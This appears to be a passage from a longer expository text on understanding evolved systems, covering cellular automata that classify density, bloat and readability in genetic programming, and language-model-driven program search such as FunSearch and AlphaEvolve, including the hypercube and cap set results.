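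The table gives the share of coin-toss rows that each rule classified correctly. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published the hand-designed rule in 1978 for a different purpose. Its scores come from *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield, who treat the rule as the best that people had designed.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
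|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block-expanding, evolved | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Best sophisticated rule, evolved | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Another sophisticated rule, evolved | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |
| Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The best evolved rule performed almost as well as the hand-designed one, and it still worked fairly well on rows much longer than those used in the search.

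Most runs never got that far, partly because the starting rows became too easy once the rules had improved. *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, 1994) gives another reason. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, but the search gained fitness early by favouring one of them, for example by expanding only blocks of 1s. That early gain kept it from finding the best strategies.

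### Regions and boundaries

To find out how the better rules worked, the group plotted the row at each step below the previous one, with 1s in black and 0s in white. Under the best rule, the row had usually settled after about a dozen steps into regions of all 0s, all 1s, and alternating 0s and 1s.

Crutchfield and another colleague, Jim Hanson, had already developed a method for analysing such pictures. A small program called a filter scans each row and blanks out every cell that continues one of the regular patterns. Only the boundaries between regions remain, as lines running down the picture. The group called these boundaries particles because they collide and each kind moves at its own constant speed.

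| Region on the left | Region on the right | Movement of the boundary per step |
|---|---|---|
| All 1s | All 0s | None |
| All 0s | Alternating | 1 cell left |
| Alternating | All 1s | 1 cell right |
| Alternating | All 0s | 3 cells left |
| All 1s | Alternating | 3 cells right |

The one remaining combination, 0s on the left and 1s on the right, doesn't last. An alternating region forms between them and grows in both directions. When two boundaries collide, the region between them disappears. The regions on either side then meet at a new boundary, or merge if they are the same kind.

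Suppose a row of 149 cells has settled into a block of 60 1s and a block of 89 0s. An alternating region opens up where the 0s meet the 1s, and each of its edges advances one cell per step. After 60 steps, it has replaced all the 1s and reached the fixed boundary on their far side. The alternating region now has 0s on both sides. Both of its edges now move left, one at three cells per step and the other, 120 cells ahead, at one cell per step. The faster edge gains two cells per step and catches up after another 60 steps. At step 120 the whole row is 0, which is correct. With 60 0s and 89 1s, the same process in mirror image would have left only 1s.

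So the rule compares the sizes of two regions by how long an edge takes to cross them. This also explains the odd entry for 0000101, a pattern that occurs where a region of 0s ends and an alternating region begins. Changing the middle cell to 1 moves that boundary one cell to the left.

Most rows settle into many regions, and the rule compares the sizes of small adjacent regions before large ones. Suppose 12 0s followed by 15 1s lie between a large region of 1s on the left and a large region of 0s on the right. The speeds in the table imply that after 18 steps only one boundary is left. It is fixed, six cells to the right of where the 12 0s met the 15 1s. Of the 27 cells, 18 are now 1 and 9 are 0, so the lead of the 1s has grown from 3 to 9. The position of the new boundary carries that result into the next comparison, which involves regions further away.

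The description also explains the mistakes. Some happen before the regions have formed. In one example, 48% of the cells started as 1, but after eight steps the all-1 regions contained 65 cells and the all-0 regions 44. The boundaries then turned the whole row to 1, which matched the larger regions but not the starting majority. In other cases the regions formed correctly, but large regions cut off smaller ones in an order that gave the minority the whole row. This second kind of mistake is more common in longer rows, which is why the scores fall as rows get longer.

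The other sophisticated rule in the score table uses stripes of the pattern 011 where the best rule uses alternating cells, and its speeds aren't symmetrical. In one row that had settled into 85 1s and 64 0s, the edge crossing the 1s gained one cell per step on the boundary ahead of it, while the edge crossing the 0s gained only half a cell per step. The 1s ran out first, and the row wrongly turned to 0. Both rules follow much the same plan, but nobody would have noticed this by comparing their tables bit by bit.

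### Predicting a rule's score from its boundaries

A description like this could sound plausible but leave out what matters. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested the description by building a model that contained boundaries but no cells. They ran the real rule on 10,000 random rows and measured how often each kind of boundary occurred once the regions had formed. Then they generated random arrangements of boundaries with the same frequencies. For each arrangement, they used the boundaries' speeds to calculate where the next collision would happen, replaced the two colliding boundaries with the result, and repeated this until no boundaries were left or time ran out.

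Crutchfield and colleagues compare the model's predictions with the measured scores of the best rule and five of its ancestors from the same run.

| Generation | Measured score | Score predicted from boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 13 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| 17 | 0.595 | 0.601 |
| 18 | 0.691 | 0.747 |
| 33 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| 64 (the best rule) | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Most predictions were within a few percent. The largest error, about 8% in generation 18, came from a slowly disappearing pattern that wasn't in the list of regions. This is a good result given how much Hordijk and colleagues simplified. For example, they treated boundaries as having no width and collisions as instantaneous.

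However, this comparison is weaker evidence than the near-perfect match for the best rule suggests. It uses only overall scores, so the model and the real rule could score the same while failing on different rows. The model also starts from measured frequencies, so it doesn't explain the first dozen steps, when the regions form.

Those early steps matter. Das and colleagues found that the hand-designed rule has the same three kinds of region, the same boundaries, the same speeds and the same collisions as their best evolved rule. Yet the hand-designed rule scored 0.816 and the evolved rule scored 0.769 in that set of tests, so the list of boundaries can't account for the difference. Das and colleagues attribute it partly to asymmetries in the evolved rule. In a separate test, the best evolved rule got 81% of the mostly-0 rows right but only 74% of the mostly-1 rows.

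### How the strategy evolved

The group had also kept the ancestors of the best rule, and the boundaries helped explain why each new stage did better.

For the first seven generations, the fittest rules each gave the same answer for every row and had a fitness of 0.5. In generation 8, a crossover joined the first part of an always-0 table to the rest of an always-1 table. The new rule still gave the answer 1 for nearly every row, but it gave 0 for rows with very few 1s, which raised its fitness to 0.61. It also produced alternating regions. To test whether these regions mattered, Crutchfield and colleagues flipped the two table entries that maintain them, separately and together. The fitness stayed at 0.61, so the regions did not yet contribute to fitness.

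By generation 13, the best rule expanded blocks of 0s and had a fitness of 0.82. It made many mistakes on rows with slightly more 1s than 0s, because it expanded a block of 0s on 86% of rows with a majority of 1s. In generation 17, that figure dropped to 12%. Contests between regions now decided the result for most rows, and these contests depended on the alternating regions. Removing the alternating regions now cut the rule's score from 0.595 to 0.54.

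Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it has no use when it first appears but becomes useful later in evolution. The alternating pattern is an unusually clear example because the researchers could remove it at each stage and measure the effect.

The remaining problem was how fast the boundaries moved. The boundary with 1s on its left and 0s on its right moved right at two cells per step in generation 8, half a cell in generation 13 and a third of a cell in generation 17. While it moved, a smaller region of 1s could overrun a larger region of 0s. In generation 18 the boundary stopped moving, and the score rose from 0.595 to 0.691. By generation 33 the rule had also stopped expanding blocks.

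A mutation changes a bit in the table, but to see why it helped, people need to know how it changed the automaton's behavior, for example by stopping a boundary from drifting. Describing the behavior in terms of boundaries therefore removed much of the training opacity as well as the inference opacity, although chance still determined which mutations turned up and when.

### The right level of description

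Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading the rule table to trying to learn how a pocket calculator finds square roots from the equations for the electrons in its chip. Those equations are complete but at the wrong level. A full record of every cell at every step has the same problem, and accuracy and speed measure only how well the rule performs. People could follow the rule once they had terms for an intermediate level of regions, boundaries and collisions, which nobody had designed into the rule and which don't appear in its table.

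The group had to find this vocabulary in the behaviour of the rows, whereas the researchers who decoded the modular addition network already had sines and cosines to try. The group was lucky, though, that the best rule's regions are easy to see once plotted, and that its plan turned out to resemble one people had designed in 1978. The group also used the method on rules evolved for a different task, in which all the cells have to end up flashing between 0 and 1 in unison. *Particle-Based Computation*, an online notebook last updated in 2025, notes that moving particles seem to appear often when people evolve local rules for global tasks. However, another system may not have parts as tidy as these.

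### No rule is perfect

No rule is right for rows of every length, so the search could not have found one however long it ran. Land and Belew proved this in 1995, and *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a shorter argument.

Suppose a perfect rule exists, and that in one step it turns some row of 11 cells with six 1s into a row with seven. Joining 100 copies of the original row end to end and adding 110 0s gives a long row with 600 1s among 1,210 cells. That is just under half, so the rule should eventually turn it into all 0s. But after one step each copy has gained a 1, so the long row has at least 694 1s, allowing for a few cells near the two ends of the copied section. The rule would then turn this majority into all 1s, which is the wrong answer for the long row it started from. Similar constructions rule out any other change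 in the number of 1s. A perfect rule would therefore have to keep that number the same at every step, so it could never turn a mixed row into all 0s or all 1s.

The proof doesn't exclude a perfect rule for rows of exactly 149 cells, and later searches did improve on the group's scores. Crutchfield and colleagues describe two. One used genetic programming and about 2,500 times as much computation. Its rule scored 0.828, but only 0.723 on rows of 999 cells, slightly below the group's best. The other search evolved the starting rows along with the rules, so that the tests got harder as the rules improved. Its best rule scored 0.863, and 0.804 on rows of 999 cells. Crutchfield and colleagues say this rule loses accuracy faster on long rows than the hand-designed one, but in their published figures both lose about 0.06 between 149 and 999 cells. The evolved rule's regions are more complicated,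 and leftover boundaries sometimes keep the row from settling.

Changing the terms of the task makes it easier. According to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016), rules that include some randomness can make the chance of error arbitrarily small, but never zero. In *Solving the Density Classification Task Using Cellular Automaton 184 with Memory*, Stone and Bull (2009) gave the cells a memory, and a rule that uses only one neighbour on each side then performed nearly as well as the best rules that use three.

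Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, got a perfect result by running two simple rules one after the other. Under the first, each 1 moves one place to the right if the next cell is 0, like a car in traffic. After three steps, the row of eleven cells from the start of this section becomes:

0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1

The 1s are in the minority, so they have spread out until no two are adjacent. The second rule, the local majority rule that got stuck before, turns every cell in this row to 0 in five steps. Each rule has only eight entries, and a person can see why the combination works. But something outside the row has to count the steps and switch rules, which the original task did not allow.

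## Evolved programs, from overgrown formulas to readable code

The cellular automaton rules were tables of bits, which mean little to a reader until someone has watched the rule run. Genetic programming evolves formulas and programs made of symbols people already know, such as plus signs and named variables. Unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, a formula also doesn't depend on hidden physical effects, so everything that determines its answer is on the page. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, count genetic programming among the "white-box" methods and contrast it with deep networks. But their paper is about a well-known problem, the tendency of evolved formulas to grow until much of what they contain does nothing.

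### Formulas as trees

In the most common form of genetic programming, each candidate is an expression tree. The tree for x × (x − 2) has a multiplication at the top with two branches. One branch ends in x, and the other leads to a subtraction, whose branches end in x and 2. The tree has five components, counting every variable, constant and operation.

Suppose the search has to find a formula that gives 1, 3, 7 and 13 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The fitness function adds up the errors at these four points, so lower is better. Crossover picks a random component in each of two parents and swaps the branches that start there. If it picks the subtraction in x × (x − 2) and the addition in (x + 1) × 3, the result is:

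| | Formula | Values | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | x × (x − 2) | 0, −1, 0, 3 | 22 |
| Parent | (x + 1) × 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 8 |
| Offspring | x × (x + 1) | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 4 |
| Offspring | (x − 2) × 3 | −6, −3, 0, 3 | 30 |

One offspring is better than both parents and the other is worse than both. The better one's output is exactly 1 too low for every input, so adding 1 would correct it. A later mutation could do this by replacing a branch with a new random one.

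The two branches here were the same size, but they don't have to be, so an expression tree can grow or shrink at each crossover. The cellular automaton's rule tables, by contrast, always had 128 bits.

### Code that does nothing

Consider this formula:

x × x + (y − y) × (z × w)

The formula always equals x squared, because y − y is zero and zero times anything is zero. Eight of its 11 components therefore have no effect on the result. The cancellation is easy to see here, but much harder to see in a formula with 300 components, where the two parts that cancel may not look alike.

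Inert code can protect a formula from harmful crossover. Suppose crossover replaces the branch at a random component of the formula above. Three of the 11 components are safe to replace: z, w and the multiplication that joins them, because the zero cancels whatever goes there. The short version, x × x, has no safe component, since almost any replacement changes its value. If the branch z × w grew to 100 components, 100 of the formula's 108 components would be safe to replace.

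If x squared is the best answer the search has found so far, the long and short versions have the same fitness. But more of the long version's offspring will be as good as their parent, so over many generations its descendants will tend to take over the population. This protection also has a drawback, as Banzhaf and Bakurov note, because a change that can't make a formula worse can't make it better either.

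### Why evolved programs grow

Researchers call this growth bloat, and it baffled many of them in the early 1990s. When a search ran long enough, the vast majority of the code had no effect. Researchers have proposed several explanations besides protection.

Langdon and Poli (1997) argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that programs should be expected to grow whenever their length can vary and the fitness function stays fixed. The search soon stops finding improvements and mostly finds new versions of the solutions it already has. A solution usually has many more long versions than short ones, so moving among them at random tends to lead to longer programs.

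For example, using only x, addition, subtraction and multiplication, there is one way to write x squared with three components, none with five, 16 with seven, and 20 with nine. The 16 formulas with seven components include x × x + (x − x) and x × (x − (x − x)).

Langdon and Poli tested their argument on programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs in which fitness determined which programs reproduced with runs in which it didn't, and found that selection by fitness caused the growth. Walter Tackett had earlier found that programs grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat at all when the search ignored fitness.

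This is good evidence that selection is necessary for bloat, but it doesn't show that Langdon and Poli's explanation is right, because the rival explanations need selection too. Protection matters only if selection disfavours damaged programs. In Tackett's own explanation, hitchhiking, useless code spreads because it happens to sit next to useful code that selection favours.

In *Removal Bias*, Soule and Foster (1998) proposed another cause. A crossover inside an inert branch is harmless, but it can remove no more than that branch contains. In the formula above, it can remove at most the three components of z × w, while the branch that replaces them can be any size. On average, harmless crossovers therefore add more code than they remove. Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli later based a theory on the finding that repeated crossover produces many very short programs. Most of these are too short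 to solve the problem, so selection removes them, and the average length rises.

These mechanisms can all operate at once. Banzhaf and Bakurov compared searches that relied mostly on crossover with ones that relied mostly on mutation. They expected more bloat with crossover, but the trees grew larger with mutation. They suggest that mutation did more damage and that inert code accumulated as protection against it. However, they inferred the damage partly from the growth, so the result only weakly supports the protection theory.

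### Keeping formulas short

The simplest remedy is a size penalty. Suppose the search minimises this score:

score = total error + c × number of components

In the earlier example, x × (x + 1) has five components and an error of 4, while x × (x + 1) + 1 has seven components and no error. The exact formula has the better (lower) score when c = 1, at 7 against 9, but the inexact one does when c = 3, at 19 against 21. Someone has to choose c before the search starts, usually without knowing how complicated the right answer is.

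A depth limit is cruder. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) allow trees up to eight levels deep, but a tree that deep can still have 255 components. They also point out that strict limits can make the population too uniform or throw away code that would have become useful.

Another method is to search for accuracy and brevity together, without setting a trade-off between them beforehand. The search keeps every formula that no other formula matches or beats on both counts. In the example, it would keep x × x (three components, error 10), x × (x + 1) and x × (x + 1) + 1. It would drop (x + 1) × 3, which has five components and an error of 8, because x × (x + 1) is just as short and more accurate. A person can then decide whether two more components are worth the extra accuracy.

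Software can also simplify trees, either during the search or afterwards. Simplifying during the search changes which trees take part in later crossovers, so it affects where the search goes. Banzhaf and Bakurov simplified copies of the trees, leaving the search unchanged, because they wanted to know how much of a normally evolved tree affects its output.

### How far evolved trees shrink

Banzhaf and Bakurov borrow two terms from biology. The genotype is the whole tree, on which crossover and mutation act, and the phenotype is the part that determines the output. To extract the phenotype, their program records the output of every branch for every training example. When two branches give the same outputs, it replaces the larger with the smaller. In the example with y − y, the whole tree gives the same outputs as the branch x × x, so only x × x is left. The method also works on branches that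 are written differently, such as 3 × x and x + x + x.

They ran the search 30 times on each of five data sets, including house prices and the heating needs of buildings, with no limit on tree size. Over 100 generations, the exact phenotypes were on average two to three times smaller than the full trees.

They also made approximate phenotypes, which were 10 to 20 times smaller, by merging branches whose outputs were merely similar. In the paper's conclusion, they mention a reduction of "up to 20 folds" that makes the trees easier to understand, but this figure applies only to the approximate versions, which don't always give the same answers as the originals. Merging similar branches improved the average tree in the population but harmed the best ones, which are the ones people would want to use. For one of the best trees on a data set about concrete, the rougher approximations left a single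 component, which Banzhaf and Bakurov admit is of little use.

So removing inert code helps, but less than you would expect from the larger figure. The exact phenotypes also grew during the search, though more slowly than the full trees. If a formula with 300 components shrinks by a factor of three, a reader still has 100 components to understand.

### What people can read

Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, consider a formula with 100 components too long. In SRBench, a large comparison of programs that search for formulas to fit data, they found that several programs produced formulas averaging more than 100 components. They blame researchers who pursue accuracy and ignore whether anyone can use the result. Their limit comes from experience, including work with hospitals, rather than an experiment. They also have their own algorithm, which does well at keeping formulas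 short. Still, a doctor would probably struggle to follow a formula that long, even if every symbol were familiar.

In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) likewise treat readability as a matter of degree, with larger models harder to read. How a model combines its variables also matters. In the additive pneumonia model, each finding has its own curve, and only a few pairs have tables. An evolved formula, however, can use the same variable in ten places, multiplied by something different each time, so a reader can't work out the variable's overall effect from any one place.

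Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure what makes a formula hard to read. They put multiple-choice questions about 1,000 random formulas online and received 334 responses, with eight answers each. Half the questions asked people to work out a formula's output or recognise its graph. For example, people had to estimate (5a + 1)/cos(b − 3.14) for a = 8 and b = 6.28, which is about −41 because the cosine of 3.14 is almost −1. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

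The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, then fitted a formula to the results:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × components − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines and square roots. A nesting is one of these operations directly inside another. The result is a percentage, and higher is better. Adding a sine lowers it more than ten times as much as adding a variable does.

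Another possible measure is Halstead effort, which dates from the 1970s and which software engineers use to estimate how hard code is to understand. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare evolved programs. It depends only on counts of operators (such as + and sin) and operands (such as x):

effort = (different operators / 2) × (operands / different operands) × length × log₂(different symbols)

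The two measures disagree about simple examples:

| Formula | Components | Readability, from the survey | Halstead effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| x × x | 3 | 78.0 | 3 |
| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| x × x + (y − y) × (z × w) | 11 | 74.4 | 69.5 |

Halstead effort rates sin(cos(x)) as nearly as easy as x × x, and the formula with inert code as far harder than either. The survey measure ranks the formula with inert code above sin(cos(x)). Neither measure reflects the fact that the formula with inert code equals x squared.

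The survey measure has other limits, which Virgolin and colleagues mostly acknowledge. After combining answers about similar formulas, they had only 73 data points, and their formula explained about half the variation. The survey used trees at most four levels deep, so its results may not apply to a formula with 100 components. A person can also calculate a formula's output without understanding it, like the clerk with the toy network.

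Virgolin and colleagues then used their measure to search for accurate and readable formulas, and compared this with a search for accurate and short ones. On most of their data sets, the most accurate formulas from the first search made smaller errors. For example, on measurements from aircraft wing sections, the typical error was 0.519 compared with 0.586, where guessing the average would give about 1. But those formulas typically had 13 components instead of five and did slightly worse on the readability measure, so at least some of the extra accuracy may have come from their length. Most people could still at least follow a formula with 13 components.

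### A language model as interpreter

When an evolved formula is too long to read, another option is to have a language model explain it. Xu and colleagues do this in *EvoSpeak* with factory scheduling rules. Whenever a machine becomes free or a job needs a machine, a rule calculates a priority for each option from quantities such as processing time, transport time and the number of queued operations. ChatGPT receives a set of evolved rules, describes the patterns in them, and writes new rules to start the next search.

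This worked fairly well as a way to start a search. In tests with a single goal, the resulting rules were significantly better than those from ordinary genetic programming in three of six cases, with no clear difference in the other three. But the rules that ChatGPT wrote tended to be longer and more complex than random ones.

The evidence about explanations is much weaker. Xu and colleagues say that the descriptions build trust and help non-experts, but they report no study with users. Their printed example also contains a clear mistake. ChatGPT describes one rule as using transport times and slack, the time a job has to spare before it is due, but the rule includes transport time and not slack.

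Another rule in the same example includes the number of operations in the queue minus itself, which is always zero, in two places. It also divides a processing time by itself, which always gives one. The search had no constants to work with, so these expressions were the only way for a rule to contain a zero or a one. In one of the two places, the rule adds the zero to another term, where it has no effect. In the other, the rule takes the smaller of zero and a long product:

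min((machine waiting time − job weight) × (…), 0)

This zero keeps the result from ever being positive, so someone who deleted every expression that looked like junk would change the rule. ChatGPT described the rule only as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, which doesn't help a reader tell which zero affects the result.

This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1. Both explanations would suit a typical case but don't match the actual one. The explanation of the scheduling rule is much easier to check, since anyone can search the rule for the word "slack". Xu and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as language models improve, which is likely. Until then, readers have to check each description against the rule, so the descriptions save less work than they seem to.

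### Language models that write the changes

Language models can also take part in the search itself. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, a language model replaces crossover and mutation. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes how FunSearch keeps programs in separate groups, called islands, and puts some of the high-scoring ones into a prompt. The language model writes a new program based on them. An automatic scorer then runs the program and rates it, so a confident but wrong suggestion gets a low score.

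FunSearch changes a single Python function. AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can change any blocks of code the user marks, according to *ImprovEvolve* (2026). Both need a problem whose solutions people can write as programs and a computer can score reliably.

The results are usually easier to read than a tree from ordinary genetic programming. Language models learn from code that people wrote, so they tend to use meaningful names and familiar structures. Their strong bias towards this kind of code also affects Langdon and Poli's argument about bloat, which assumes that the search wanders without bias among equally good programs. But the scorer doesn't reward clarity unless someone designs it to, so a high-scoring program may still be long, or work for reasons nobody understands.

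### A program that mathematicians could explain

In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a question about permutations. The question concerns a network with a point for each possible order of n items and a line between any two orders that differ by swapping two items. This network contains squares, cubes and their higher-dimensional relatives, called hypercubes. The mathematicians wanted to know how large the dimension of certain hypercubes could be. A computer can search the whole network only when n is very small.

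Williamson (2026) reports in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that FunSearch found larger hypercubes than the team had expected, and that AlphaEvolve then found a much better program overnight. The scorer averaged each program's results over lists of 10 to 50 items, but the new program seemed to work for lists of any length, and the team "didn't understand why". The next step, which Williamson compares to decompiling (turning machine code back into something a person can read), took several days.

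The construction they found depends on reversing binary digits. If eight items are numbered 0 to 7, the number 1 is 001 in binary, which becomes 100, or 4. Similarly, 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. Doing this for every number gives the order 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The hypercube consists of this order, its reverse, and every order between them in a standard mathematical ranking.

A chessboard shows why this works. Each column has one rook, at the height given by the number in that position. The board can be divided into equal blocks of 1 by 8, 2 by 4, 4 by 2 or 8 by 1 squares, and whichever shape is used, every block contains exactly one rook. Joining two neighbouring blocks makes a block of 16 squares with two rooks, and the second rook is either higher or lower than the first. There are 12 of these larger blocks, four each of 2 by 8, 4 by 4 and 8 by 2. Each allows two arrangements,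 and every combination of the 12 choices gives exactly one order, so the orders correspond to the corners of a 12-dimensional hypercube.

Ellenberg and colleagues proved that the same construction works whenever the number of items is a power of 2. The table compares their result with an earlier one by Nathan Reading and with a limit that no hypercube can exceed.

| Items | Dimension, Reading | Dimension, new construction | Upper limit |
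|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| 16 | 22 | 32 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 1,534 | 5,120 | 10,240 |

Reading the code mattered here because the scorer had tested nothing longer than 50 items, and no amount of testing could have covered every length. The mathematicians could prove the general result because they had found the reason behind the pattern. They also discovered that orders with this property had already appeared in numerical integration and mathematical finance, which were not part of the problem given to AlphaEvolve.

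### A record without a reason

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of equal-length lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two-digit lists, for example, 00, 01 and 02 can't all belong, because their first digits add up to 0 and their second digits to 3. The largest known cap set for eight-digit lists had 496 members until FunSearch found one with 512.

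This is easy to check. For any two lists in the set, only one other list would complete a forbidden trio, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the set. But Jordan Ellenberg, who had also worked on FunSearch, and his colleagues write that nobody has found a satisfying explanation for why this cap set is so large, and that there may not be one.

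The code that builds the cap set is short, and a programmer can follow every line. It ranks the lists, and a fixed procedure then goes through them in that order, adding each one that doesn't complete a forbidden trio. The program has what Creel calls structural transparency, since people know how the code carries out its rules, but nobody can explain why this particular ranking leads to 512 members rather than, say, 490.

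Reading the code was more useful on a closely related problem. The FunSearch team noticed symmetries in some of the high-scoring programs, restricted later searches to solutions with the same symmetries, and got better results. However, the symmetries didn't explain the record for eight digits.

Ellenberg and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve has matched or slightly improved on the best known examples in dozens of problems, but that the improvements are typically hard to interpret. Part of the reason may be how people set up the scoring. The hypercube programs had to do well on lists of many different lengths, which favours a general pattern, whereas a search for the largest cap set with exactly eight digits can succeed through a coincidence that occurs only at eight digits. The hypercube problem had also received less attention, so there was still a simple pattern to find.

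Whether the missing explanation matters depends on what people want. The cap set proves that 512 is possible, even if no one ever explains it. But Williamson argues that mathematicians have long treated proof as a stand-in for understanding, and that it is becoming a less reliable one. He mentions a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof about Pythagorean triples. He expects more proofs without understanding and thinks mathematicians will have to change what they reward.

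### Studying the code in 2026

Most users of these systems won't be mathematicians with several days to study one program. *EvoMaestro* (2026), which presents a tool for following and steering such searches, notes that scientists and engineers may be good judges of an idea in their own field but need help connecting it with the generated code.

*InferenceEvolve* (2026) evolved programs that estimate cause and effect from data, then examined 144 evolved programs alongside 28 unevolved ones. The researchers compared the programs' lengths and measured how closely each one's text resembled seven standard methods. They also had three language models describe the programs and instructed them to cover only what the code does, without speculating. That instruction addresses the kind of mistake ChatGPT made about slack, though a language model may not always follow it. The comparison with standard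 methods can show a reader where to start, but two programs with similar text may behave differently.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The researchers wanted to learn from reading the programs, so they analysed the simplest ones that still predicted well, as measured by Halstead effort, rather than the best predictors. They treat what they read as hypotheses about how the players choose their moves, since a program can predict a player's next move correctly without choosing it the way the player does.
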